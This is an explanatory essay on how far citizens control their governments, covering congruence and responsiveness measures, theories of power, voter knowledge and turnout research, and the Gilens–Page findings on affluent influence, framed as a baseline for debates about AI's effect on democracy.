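# How far ordinary citizens control their governments, and the baseline for judging AI's effect on democracy

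## What it means for citizens to control a government

Popular control of government is the extent to which people determine what their government does. Democracies pursue it mainly through elections, on the theory that politicians who need votes will either share the public's wishes or follow them. Political scientists have spent more than sixty years measuring how far that happens, mostly in the United States, and they still disagree.

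Their measurements now bear on a debate about artificial intelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces them. They assume that these systems are now "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the systems do not satisfy people completely or in every case. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, says more bluntly that governments respond to people now because people drive economic and social progress, and would respond far less once AI drove it instead. In both accounts, how much influence people would lose depends on how much control citizens have today, and so on what counts as control.

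### Congruence, responsiveness and influence

Researchers use three measures that are easy to confuse. *Congruence* is the match between policy and what most people want, whatever the reason. *Responsiveness* is how much more likely a policy is to pass, or how much further it moves, as public support for it rises. *Influence* is causal, meaning that a group has influence over a policy if the policy would have been different had the group wanted something else.

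A heater stuck at 20 degrees suits a tenant who likes 20 degrees. The temperature is congruent with the tenant's wishes, but the tenant has no influence over it. Asking whether the tenant is comfortable would not reveal this. It would become clear only when the tenant wanted a different temperature, such as 18 degrees, and could not get it.

The standard way to put opinion and policy together is a straight line:

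**Policy = α + β × Preferences + error**

The slope, β, is how much policy changes when preferences change by one unit, and it is the usual measure of responsiveness. If the outcome is a yes-or-no vote, β is the increase in the chance of a yes for each extra point of public support. The intercept, α, is the level of policy when the preference variable is zero, so it includes any constant tilt for or against a policy that opinion does not change. The error term covers everything else, including party control, lobbying, court rulings, accidents and bad polling. Policy matches preferences everywhere only if both are measured on the same scale, α is 0, β is 1 and there is no error.

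Minimum wages show how much slope and match can differ, because the law and the public's wishes are both in dollars. *Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler, 2019) compared American state minimum wages with what residents wanted. The Concord Monitor quoted its estimate that the laws had a conservative bias of $2.56 in states without direct democracy, and 90 cents less in states where citizens can put legislation on the ballot. In a simplified case where every state's minimum wage is exactly $2.56 below what its residents want, no state has the law its people want, yet the states are perfectly responsive. A state whose residents want a dollar more has a minimum wage a dollar higher, so β is 1. The whole shortfall is in α, which is −$2.56.

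Responding to a change in public opinion can leave policy further from what citizens want than doing nothing would. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, gives the example of a state with an $11 minimum wage whose citizens want $10, then change their minds and want $11. If the government responds to that one-dollar shift by raising the wage to $12, the wage is still a dollar too high, whereas leaving it at $11 would match what citizens now want.

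This might be only a mathematical possibility, so Matsusaka checked whether the two measures move together in practice. In 23 American states, voters can challenge a law passed by the legislature and decide in a referendum whether to approve or repeal it. For 33 such laws in ten states, Matsusaka compared 4,192 legislators' votes with the referendum results in their own districts. Legislators sided with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. Across the full sample, β was 1.08, meaning that each additional percentage point of support in a district was associated with a 1.08-percentage-point higher chance that its legislator voted yes.

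Across individual chambers and laws, however, the slope explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the match. North Dakota's senate had the steepest slope, on a 2015 law, but only 35.6 percent of its votes matched the districts. California's senate had the most negative slope, on a 1998 law, and 75 percent of its votes matched. Some of this must be noise, because a state senate has few members from which to estimate a slope. But the two measures also disagreed when votes were pooled. Votes matched the districts 79.6 percent of the time on laws that voters went on to approve and 48.8 percent on laws they repealed, yet the slope was lower for the approved laws. The 66 percent figure also may not hold for laws in general, because laws reach a referendum when someone objects strongly enough to collect signatures. Earlier studies of whole policies, which Matsusaka (2025) reviews in a companion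 article in the *Journal of Politics*, found that policy matches the majority only about half the time.

Matsusaka concludes that researchers should not use responsiveness as a stand-in for congruence. That is right if representation means that policy matches what citizens want. The slope, β, is still useful for studying control because it shows whether policy differs where citizens' wishes differ. But it does not establish that citizens influence policy. β would also be positive if opinion followed politicians, or if an event such as a recession moved both opinion and policy.

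A measure of responsiveness (β) can miss one group's advantage over another, because that advantage can appear in the intercept (α). In a 2026 exchange on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?*, the political scientist Peter Enns accepted that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than low-income people do. He places that advantage in α and treats it as a different mechanism from responsiveness. But if the affluent's greater support does raise a proposal's chances, they have influence in the causal sense, even if it appears in α.

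### How a powerless majority can win most of the time

Congruence has a weakness of its own, which a little arithmetic brings out. Divide a society into elites and a majority. Let *a* be the share of issues on which the two agree, and *w* the share of the remaining issues that the majority wins. Assume that policies both sides want always pass. The majority then gets its way on this share of issues:

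**C = a + (1 − a)w**

The three cases below adapt an example from a 2026 forum on policy responsiveness in the *Journal of Public Policy*.

| Case | Agreement (*a*) | Majority's wins on disputed issues (*w*) | Congruence (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elites always win disputes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 80% |
| Even split of disputes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% |
| Elites win most disputes | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% |

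The majority has more influence in the bottom society than in the top one, even though the bottom society has the lowest congruence and the top two are tied (last column). If the majority changes its mind on an issue where it used to agree with the elites, policy stays the same in the top society, because elites win every dispute there. Policy changes half the time in the middle society and a quarter of the time in the bottom one.

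The formula leaves out at least two complications. First, legislatures often fail to pass policies that nearly everyone wants. If such policies passed only three times in four, congruence in the top row would drop from 80 to 60 percent, even though each side would win the same share of disputed issues. Second, *w* measures the majority's influence only if the majority's wishes caused its wins. When a large industry sides with the public on the disputed issues that the public wins, the industry may have caused those wins instead.

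Political scientists call the top row *coincidental representation*, in which people get the policy they want because a more powerful group wants it too, and only for as long as that group does. Enns once proposed that middle-income Americans do not revolt against their lack of influence because policy usually matches their preferences anyway. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) replied by maintaining the distinction between influence and congruence. Gilens, whose work finds that the affluent have far more influence than everyone else, repeated an earlier description of ordinary citizens as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory".

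### Choosing politicians and moving them

Citizens can influence policy through elections in two ways. They can elect politicians who already share their views and who then follow their own convictions. Or politicians who disagree with voters can follow voters' wishes, against their own views, because they fear losing their seats.

The referendum votes favour selection over adaptation, which gets most of the attention in economic theory. In the working version of the *Journal of Politics* article, Matsusaka (2024) found that legislators' own ideology explained most of their votes and that constituents' opinion came second. Competitive elections, term limits, media attention and party pressure had no reliable connection with congruence. In the later comparison of methods, legislators from safe districts matched their constituents more often than those from competitive ones (67.7 against 60.4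 percent), the opposite of what we would expect if fear of defeat kept legislators in line with voters. This may be because it is easier to tell what a lopsided district wants. Congruence was also about ten points lower in states with term limits, where some legislators can no longer run again. That result fits adaptation better, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

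Selection gives voters real influence if they would have picked someone else had they wanted something else. It is slow, however, because voters who change their minds have to wait for an election and for a candidate who agrees with them. Some of the resemblance between politicians and their districts is also not a result of anyone's choice, since people who live in the same place often think alike.

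### Three forms of power

Everything so far concerns issues that somebody put up for decision and on which people already held opinions. An older argument about power deals with how issues come up for decision and how people form their opinions on them.

The simplest form of power is winning decisions. Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power*, a textbook chapter by David Hubert, traces this idea to Robert Dahl, who said that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl studied who prevailed in the local politics of New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s, and found competing elites who often compromised. The great advantage of his method is that anyone can check who won.

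*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz 1962) objected that this leaves out *agenda control*, the power over which questions come up for decision. A person or group that can keep threatening questions out of public debate doesn't have to win a vote on them. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz 1963) called this process nondecision-making and gave an example from a study of a small rural town. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew the town's dominant values, its habit of settling everything unanimously, and the shortage of professionals among its leaders. Since their grievances never came to a vote, a count of the town's decisions would have found no conflict over the schools.

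Nobody can observe a non-event, but Bachrach and Baratz answer that researchers can observe the suppressed grievance and the rules and values that keep it down. Measures of congruence have a practical problem, because *a* and *w* are both shares of the issues that a researcher has managed to list, and the lists come largely from questions that pollsters thought worth asking or that legislatures took up.

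In *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes added another form of power, *shaping what people want*. Bachrach and Baratz still assumed a conflict, even if a hidden one. Lukes argues, in passages quoted in the blog essay *Lukes on power* (2010), that the most effective power stops the conflict from arising, so that people may be unaware of their own "real interests".

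Hubert's textbook chapter illustrates all three forms with one invented case, a US Senate bill to tax estates worth more than $10 million. The bill loses outright, 56 votes to 44. Even before the debate began, the filibuster had made the bill harder to pass by in effect requiring 60 votes. Many people who will never leave $10 million to anyone also oppose the tax, because they have come to think of it as a "death tax" that they might have to pay.

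If elites can shape preferences, as Lukes argues, then β can be high and congruence perfect in a society where the public has no independent say, because the preferences on the right-hand side of the equation are themselves an elite product. Lukes's idea is useful for describing this possibility, but it is also easy to misuse. A person of modest means may oppose estate taxes on principle, so calling that opinion manufactured requires evidence of how the person came by it. Without that requirement, a theorist could use the idea to overrule anyone who disagrees. Lukes at least says that claims about real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute.

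### Explicit and implicit control

Elections are only one way citizens influence their governments. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit human actions, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit influence people have because institutions rely on their labour and thinking. Applied to the state, *explicit control* is influence through channels built for it, such as votes, petitions and referendums. *Implicit control* is the influence people have because the state needs their work, taxes, military service or compliance. It doesn't depend on voting, so it can exist in a dictatorship, and people can exert it without intending to.

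Implicit control is hard to see when it works. Bachrach and Baratz describe what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will accept can get every one passed and still have no power over Congress. Similarly, if a ruler never proposes a tax that would set off a revolt, there are no revolts and the subjects look obedient, even though they have shaped the tax code.

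It is also hard to measure because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society without it. The closest examples may be states that live on oil revenue and need little of their citizens' labour. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* presents these states as a preview of governments funded by taxes on AI. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because even an oil state needs people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks.

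### Why democracies do not aim at full obedience

Scudder and Grillos, a political theorist and an empirical political scientist who wrote for the 2026 forum, ask of any measured level of responsiveness, "compared to what?" Zero is the wrong baseline because citizens and representatives would agree on some things even if neither responded to the other. A perfect match with majority opinion is also the wrong baseline, because majorities can want undemocratic things. If a near-unanimous public wanted to strip a minority of its political rights, a legislature would be doing its job by refusing.

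Constitutions provide for such refusals. When a court strikes down a popular law because it violates someone's rights, the system has worked as intended, but a researcher comparing policy with opinion would record a failure of congruence. Deliberation can also lead to laws that differ from what people first wanted. Scudder and Grillos borrow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's image of "sluices", through which raw social power must pass before it becomes law, so that public argument can filter and change what people want. On this view, it is not a defect for opinion to move in response to leaders, provided that people change their minds because of what they learned in a fair exchange. This view is in tension with that of Lukes, for whom the same change might be domination, and a regression of policy on opinion cannot distinguish the two.

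None of this excuses a government that ignores people. Scudder and Grillos treat outcomes that consistently go against the public, or against one minority, as a sign that something may be wrong with the procedures that produced them. They don't say how much congruence is acceptable, and they doubt that theory can supply a threshold. They advise comparing congruence across periods, countries, groups and issues.

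## Surveys and experiments on voters: knowledge, apathy and turnout

Voters can control a government through elections only if they have some idea of what they want and what the government has done, and vote on that basis. Since the 1950s, researchers have found that many voters fall short on each count. One of the oldest explanations, from the economist Anthony Downs, is that falling short can be sensible.

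### Why a rational citizen might learn little about politics

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, treats political information like any other purchase, worth getting only if it brings in more than it costs. Most of the cost is time. The return is the gain from voting for the right party instead of the wrong one, and a voter collects that gain only if the vote decides the election. Otherwise the same party takes office whatever the voter does. So the return is:

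**Expected return = p × B**

Here *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, and *B* is the benefit if the better party wins.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated *p* for the 2008 American presidential election, using state forecasts from a week before the vote. Candidates win the presidency state by state, so a single vote matters only if the voter's state is necessary for victory and the rest of that state's vote is tied. The chance of this is the chance that the state is necessary, multiplied by the chance of a tie if it is. If a state had a 5 percent chance of being necessary and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a tie in that event, each of its voters would have a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election. By this estimate, the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance, and voters in the four states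 where a vote was most likely to matter had about a 1 in 10 million chance.

The table multiplies the 2008 chances by two invented stakes.

| Benefit if the better candidate wins | Average voter | Voter in one of the closest states |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to the voter alone | 0.017 cents | 0.1 cents |
| $100 to each of 300 million people | $500 | $3,000 |

A voter who counts only the personal benefit has no reason to read about the candidates. Downs calls political ignorance "a highly rational response to the facts of political life", and denies that it comes from "unpatriotic apathy". He makes exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close race, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. Everyone also picks up some information without looking for it, from conversation or the car radio.

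The result changes if voters care about other people, because the total benefit grows with the population while the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks at roughly the same rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof that this chance cannot be tiny in a contested election with a single national count. Gelman's blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents the proof as an answer to people who put the chance as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. Suppose the underdog has a probability *u* of winning among *n* voters. About *n*/2 vote totals would give the underdog victory, so their average probability is *u* divided by *n*/2, or 2*u*/*n*. If the forecast has a single peak, on the favourite's side, these winning totals become less likely the further they are from a tie. A tie is therefore at least as likely as the average winning total. With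 10 million voters and an underdog who has a 10 percent chance, the probability of a tie is at least 1 in 50 million.

The bound does not apply when one side is almost certain to win. Gelman notes that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, even though fewer than about 20 million Californians vote. But in a close race with high stakes, someone who cares about the country has a good reason to vote and to study the candidates, since a vote for the wrong one does as much harm as a vote for the right one does good.

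Downs also explains why equal votes need not bring equal influence. An informed electorate benefits everyone with similar interests, including those who never helped to inform it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. But a company that stands to gain millions from one clause of a tax bill will study that clause, lobby for it and pay to persuade voters who have never heard of it. In Downs's model, politicians who want to win have to give people with such large stakes more than their share of attention, even if nobody is dishonest or irrational. Voters can protect themselves with little effort by judging parties on their general ideology instead of studying every policy. That works as long as parties stick to their ideologies, and Downs expects them to, because voters desert parties they can't rely on.

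### When mistakes cancel out and when they add up

An electorate can choose the better candidate even if most voters know nothing. Suppose that 10 million people vote, that 90 percent of them know nothing and toss a coin, and that the other 10 percent all recognise the better candidate. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, because chance would typically shift each candidate's total among them by only a thousand or two. The better candidate gets about 45 percent of the vote from the coin-tossers and another 10 percent from the informed voters, and wins by about a million votes.

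The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the same case about opinion polls. They argued that, under the right conditions, individual errors will "tend to cancel each other out" and leave a meaningful collective opinion (quoted in Caplan 2002, *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*).

The most important condition is that the errors don't favour one side. If the uninformed voters in the example favour the worse candidate by 56 to 44, the better one gets only 49.6 percent and loses. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that voters' mistakes about economics do lean one way. In one survey he cites, 41 percent of Americans thought foreign aid was one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while only 14 percent named Social Security, the public pension system, which is among the largest.

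Few political questions have answers that anyone can look up, so Caplan also compared the public's views with those of experts. In a 1996 survey, 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same 37 questions about the economy. Many questions asked whether something was a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy was not doing better. The table gives average answers, on a scale from 0 (no reason) to 2 (major reason).

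| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Caplan found that economists' higher incomes and safer jobs explained little of the gaps between their views and the public's. Adjusting for income, job security, race and sex narrowed the gaps only mildly. Among the public, income made almost no difference to economic beliefs after he adjusted for education and ideology, but education made a large difference. With other characteristics held equal, 69 percent of the least educated respondents called immigration a major problem, compared with 26 percent of the most educated.

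The foreign-aid question is stronger evidence of error than disagreement with economists, because it has a right answer. Experts have been wrong before, as Caplan concedes, and someone who objects to high profits may be answering an economic question with a moral complaint. Still, gaps this large are hard to explain if voters' errors cancel out.

Caplan explains voters' mistaken beliefs as "rational irrationality". Some false beliefs are pleasant to hold, and indulging them does a voter almost no personal harm, because one vote is so unlikely to change policy. He compares the result to air pollution, which is trivial from one person but serious from millions. The explanation could apply even to voters who care about others, since they don't personally bear the consequences of getting the facts wrong either.

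Caplan's argument about bad policy depends on voters having real power. He says that voters who are wrong about immigration get the wrong immigration policy because politicians have to please them. He wants courts and experts to overrule majorities more often, and thinks officials should use whatever freedom they have to depart from public opinion. These changes would achieve little if voters already had no influence.

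### Whether people have the opinions they report

People can be systematically wrong only if they have beliefs, and Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, doubted that many of them did. He used a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that the figure for members of Congress would be about 18 in 20.

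The pattern over three interviews suggested that people had not simply changed their minds. Answers in the first interview predicted those in the third just as well as answers in the second did. If views had drifted gradually, the second interview would have predicted the third better. Converse concluded that on a given issue most people either have fixed opinions or answer at random. If everyone fell into one of these two groups, agreement by 13 people in 20 would mean that about 30 percent had fixed opinions and 70 percent were guessing.

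Converse's model fitted almost perfectly on the question where he most expected it to, whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had truly changed their minds. Party loyalty was much more stable than any policy view. Views about school desegregation and jobs were more stable than views about foreign aid. Different people cared about different issues, so he described the public as divided into small "issue publics".

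Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, applied a model that allowed for vague wording and answer categories to the main earlier study, and blamed the questions for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the same questions about it, and took this as evidence that the questions worked for people who had opinions. But a vague question could also be easier for someone who has thought about the subject, so the test does not entirely rule out Achen's explanation.

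The dispute has lasted because both sides can account for random changes in people's answers. *A Theory of Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1992) notes that studies that interviewed people three to five times suggest almost all the instability is random. It explains this by proposing that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested these explanations with new experiments. They typically asked people to choose between two options, distracted them with a few similar questions, and then repeated the original question in the same survey. Nothing relevant could have changed in between, and respondents did not seem to notice the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent changed their answer. Rewriting four questions from a leading election survey to meet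 modern standards made no significant difference, and neither did prompting people to think of the same consideration before both answers.

Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is randomness in how people make decisions, and that neither missing opinions nor bad questions explain most of it. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and that they knew nothing else. Respondents then voted for four offices. A was the best choice every time, but 45 percent picked B at least once. Some may have been hedging, and nothing was at stake, but the result suggests that people can know which option is better and still not choose it consistently.

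Their 23 percent is compatible with fairly firm preferences. Someone who picks the same option 87 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will answer a repeated question differently about 23 percent of the time. Across a large electorate, these inconsistencies mostly average out. People with no opinion, however, pull every poll towards an even split. If 30 percent of the public has a real opinion and favours a policy by 80 to 20, while everyone else picks at random, a poll will show 59 percent support. A politician who reads it will see mild approval, even though the people with a real opinion are strongly in favour.

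### How voters judge a government's record

Voters might control a government without following policy, by voting it out if life got worse. Politicians who expected this would try to make life better. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels dispute even this limited form of control, arguing that voters are poor judges of what a government is responsible for.

Achen and Bartels's most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916. President Woodrow Wilson could hardly have prevented them. But Achen and Bartels compared New Jersey's counties, allowing for how each had voted in 1912, and estimated that the attacks cost Wilson about three percentage points of the vote in the beach counties that November.

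The finding has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall compiled data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they analyzed the data in other reasonable ways. They also looked for similar apparent effects in coastal counties in elections without shark attacks, and found them often enough that the 1916 result could easily have been chance.

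Achen and Bartels have better evidence on the economy. In presidential elections since the Second World War, the president's party has done well when incomes grew in the months just before the vote, while growth earlier in the term has mattered much less. A president under whom incomes grow by 3 percent a year for three years and 1 percent in the fourth leaves people far better off than one under whom incomes stagnate for three years and then grow by 4 percent. But voters who look only at the last year will prefer the second president. A government that understands this can time good news for the election. The pattern rests on fewer than twenty elections, so its exact size is uncertain.

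Voters' focus on the election year may also be easier to correct than it looks. In *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014), Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found in surveys and experiments that people meant to judge presidents on the whole term but relied on the election year because it was easier to recall. When the researchers gave them the total growth over the term, a figure a newspaper could have printed, they no longer gave the final year extra weight.

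### Following a party, even against democracy

Voters who agree with a politician they support may have chosen that politician for their policies, or may have adopted the politician's views out of loyalty. Lenz tested these explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly while an issue was becoming prominent. If policy drives votes, people's earlier views on the issue should predict which candidate they move towards. If loyalty comes first, their earlier choice of candidate should predict how their views on the issue change.

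Lenz mostly found the second pattern. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, and Al Gore opposed it. As people learned where the candidates stood, they tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already supported, and few switched candidates over the issue. Voters did respond to performance, especially on the economy.

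Copying a party's position can be a reasonable shortcut. As Downs suggested, a person with no time to study pensions may do well to copy a party that shares their values. But this weakens voters' control over the issue, because a politician who can change supporters' minds does not need to fear them. It also means that policy and opinion can match because opinion moved toward policy. Lenz's cases are mostly issues on which many voters began with weak views or did not know the parties' positions, so we can learn less from them about subjects such as abortion, where people often know what they want.

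The limits matter most when a politician threatens the rules that let voters remove politicians. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik studied this in *Democracy in America?* (2020), with a survey experiment on 1,691 Americans. Respondents chose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, policies and personal background varied at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party. The researchers assigned these positions at random, so they could measure how much support candidates lost by taking each one.

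Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percent of the vote on average. That would be enough to lose most competitive elections, but the figure came partly from contests where the candidates were otherwise similar, which made switching easy. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would punish an undemocratic position in more realistic contests, where the candidates had different parties and platforms. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were the least willing to do so.

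These candidates were hypothetical, and a real scandal might bring protests, court cases and weeks of news coverage. Voters who stay loyal may still care about democracy, because with a single vote they can't reject a candidate's conduct and keep the candidate's tax policy. The more the parties differ on policy, the more voters must give up to defend democratic rules, and the more a politician can break those rules without losing their votes.

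### Who votes, and why others stay at home

Many citizens do not vote. According to the US Census Bureau, 65 percent of voting-age citizens voted in the 2024 presidential election, including about 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24 and 75 percent of those 65 and over. Turnout varies at least as much by income as by age. In the bureau's survey on the 2020 election, roughly half of citizens in the poorest families said they had voted, compared with more than four in five of those in families with incomes above $100,000. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because some people say they voted when they did not.

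About 60 percent of registered voters in Britain voted in the 2024 general election. The polling company Ipsos estimated turnout at under 40 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and over 70 percent among those 65 and over. Turnout was about 83 percent in Germany's 2025 election and about 90 percent that year in Australia, where voting is compulsory. In Switzerland's 2023 parliamentary election it was about 47 percent, but the Swiss also vote on laws and constitutional changes several times a year, so low turnout for parliament does not mean they have little control.

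Unequal turnout changes each group's share of the vote. If young adults are 10 percent of citizens and vote at 48 percent when the national rate is 65 percent, they cast about 7.4 percent of the votes. How much this matters for policy depends on whether non-voters want different things from voters.

Only some non-voters are apathetic, in the sense that they don't care who governs. Others care a great deal but live in a district where one party always wins by 30 points. They are right that their vote is unlikely to change the result, and they would be right even if the government did everything the majority wanted, because one vote rarely decides an election. Still others believe that neither party would do anything about the rents or wages that matter to them. That is a claim about how the political system works, and it could be true or false.

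Turnout figures cannot separate these people, but researchers can survey them about their reasons. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries whether elected officials care what people like them think. In the median country, 74 percent said they do not, and 42 percent said no party represented their views well. In a 2023 survey of 30 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, only about 30 percent of people felt their political system gave people like them a say in what the government does. Among those who felt they had a say, 69 percent trusted their national government, compared with 22 percent of those who felt they had none.

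Many people, then, doubt that taking part will help, which is different from not caring. But their survey answers are weak evidence of how much influence they have. A voter can feel powerful after their side wins and ignored after it loses, even if the rules stay the same. Someone may also give up on politics because they believe officials don't respond, and officials may then neglect people who don't vote, making a mistaken belief true.

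Public ignorance also gives politicians less freedom than it might seem to, because they anticipate how voters would react if they learned of a decision (the "rule of anticipated reactions"). A senator may vote against a pension cut that few constituents have heard of, for fear that an opponent would advertise a vote for it until election day. Interviews with pensioners would show only that most hadn't heard of the cut. Poorly informed voters are less able to control a government, but finding out whether policy ignores them requires comparing what they wanted with what the government did.

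## Comparing the wishes of rich and poor with the laws that pass

Martin Gilens has made the largest such comparison for the United States. He and his research assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. They then checked news reports and government records to see whether each change happened within four years. About a third of the changes (588) happened in that time.

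Different polls use different income brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve to the answers to each question, showing how support varied with income. He used the curve to estimate support at the 10th percentile of income (the poor), the 50th (the middle) and the 90th (the affluent). *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) puts the household income of the affluent at about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Few of the questions are about tax breaks or subsidies for one or two companies, where Downs expected the public to have least influence.

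### Slopes for the poor, the middle and the affluent

Gilens's *Affluence and Influence* (2012) reports that, across all the policies, the slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reproduces Gilens's results, then criticises the conclusions he drew from them.

Income groups tend to like the same policies, so a positive slope for the poor does not show that they had influence. Support among the affluent correlated at 0.84 with support among the poor and at 0.94 with support among the middle, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Even if politicians listened only to the affluent, policies that the poor liked would pass more often than policies that the poor disliked.

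Gilens tried to solve this by keeping only the policies on which support differed between income groups by more than ten percentage points. The slopes for the poor and the middle class then fell to nearly zero.

| Policies included | Slope for the less affluent group | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,779 (poor and affluent) | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 723 with a gap between poor and affluent | 0.02 | 0.46 |
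| 322 with a gap between middle and affluent | −0.01 | 0.47 |

These slopes are in log-odds, which are hard to read. For the 723 policies in the middle row, a rise in support among the affluent from 20 to 80 percent goes with a rise in the chance of adoption from about 20 to 47 percent. The same rise in support among the poor goes with a rise from about 34 to 35 percent. Gilens concluded that the typical voter's wishes made no difference to what the government did.

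Gilens and Page then added organised interest groups. For 43 powerful organisations and industries, the team had recorded which side each took on every policy. The score for a policy was the logarithm of the number of groups in favour (plus one) minus the logarithm of the number against (plus one), with half weight for groups that held their position less strongly. The logarithm makes an eleventh ally count for less than a second. Gilens and Page put everything into one equation:

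**Adoption = α + β₁ × Middle + β₂ × Affluent + β₃ × Interest groups + error**

Each slope estimates how the chance of adoption changes with one group's wishes while the other two stay the same. The table compares these slopes with those from testing each group alone.

| Group | Slope when tested alone | Slope when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
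| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page estimated that a policy had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most middle-income people wanted it. The chance was 18 percent if one in five affluent people wanted it and 45 percent if four in five did. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Business groups had a larger estimated effect on policy than mass-membership groups such as unions (slopes of 0.43 and 0.24), mainly because more business groups took part, as a single business group had about as much influence as a single membership group.

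Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not called it one. Their model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in which policies passed, so most of what determines whether a policy passes is outside the model. American government also makes change hard for everyone, including the affluent. Bashir (2015) calculated from the same data that changes happened 52 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of the affluent wanted them, compared with 47 percent when at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans did.

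### Could the model have missed the middle's influence?

Bashir also tested whether Gilens and Page's model would detect influence by middle-income citizens if it existed. He ran the regression on simulated data in which their true slope was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In more than 20 percent of trials, the model's estimate of the middle-income slope was essentially zero.

Gilens replied that Bashir's artificial data were flawed. Bashir had calculated a continuous outcome and then converted it to a yes or no, which shrank the middle's true slope from 0.41 to 0.30. He had also thrown out about 95 percent of his datasets, keeping only those in which each group's slope, tested alone, was close to the one in the real data. In the datasets he kept, the middle's estimated slope averaged 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without these two steps, estimates near zero came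 up less than 1 percent of the time.

The reply is convincing about the simulation. Bashir had a reason to want artificial data that resembled the real data, but he selected datasets with a weak link between middle-income citizens' views and policy, so he was bound to find weak links. Neither side used its simulation to test the correction for survey error that Gilens and Page had built into their model. That correction later proved to be the model's weak point.

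### How often the groups disagree, and who wins

*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argues that middle-income people can be represented coincidentally, because the affluent share their priorities, even on policies where the two groups' levels of support differ. Suppose that 72 percent of middle-income people and 60 percent of affluent people want more money for schools, while 52 percent and 40 percent, respectively, want a higher minimum wage. The gap is 12 points on both policies, but both groups support school funding more. A politician who follows either group is therefore more likely to fund schools than to raise the minimum wage.

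Real opinions follow this pattern fairly closely. Even on policies where support among the middle and the affluent differed by more than ten points, the two groups' support correlated at 0.68. Enns estimated that policy would have been about the same if politicians had ignored the affluent and responded to the middle as strongly as Gilens thought they responded to the affluent.

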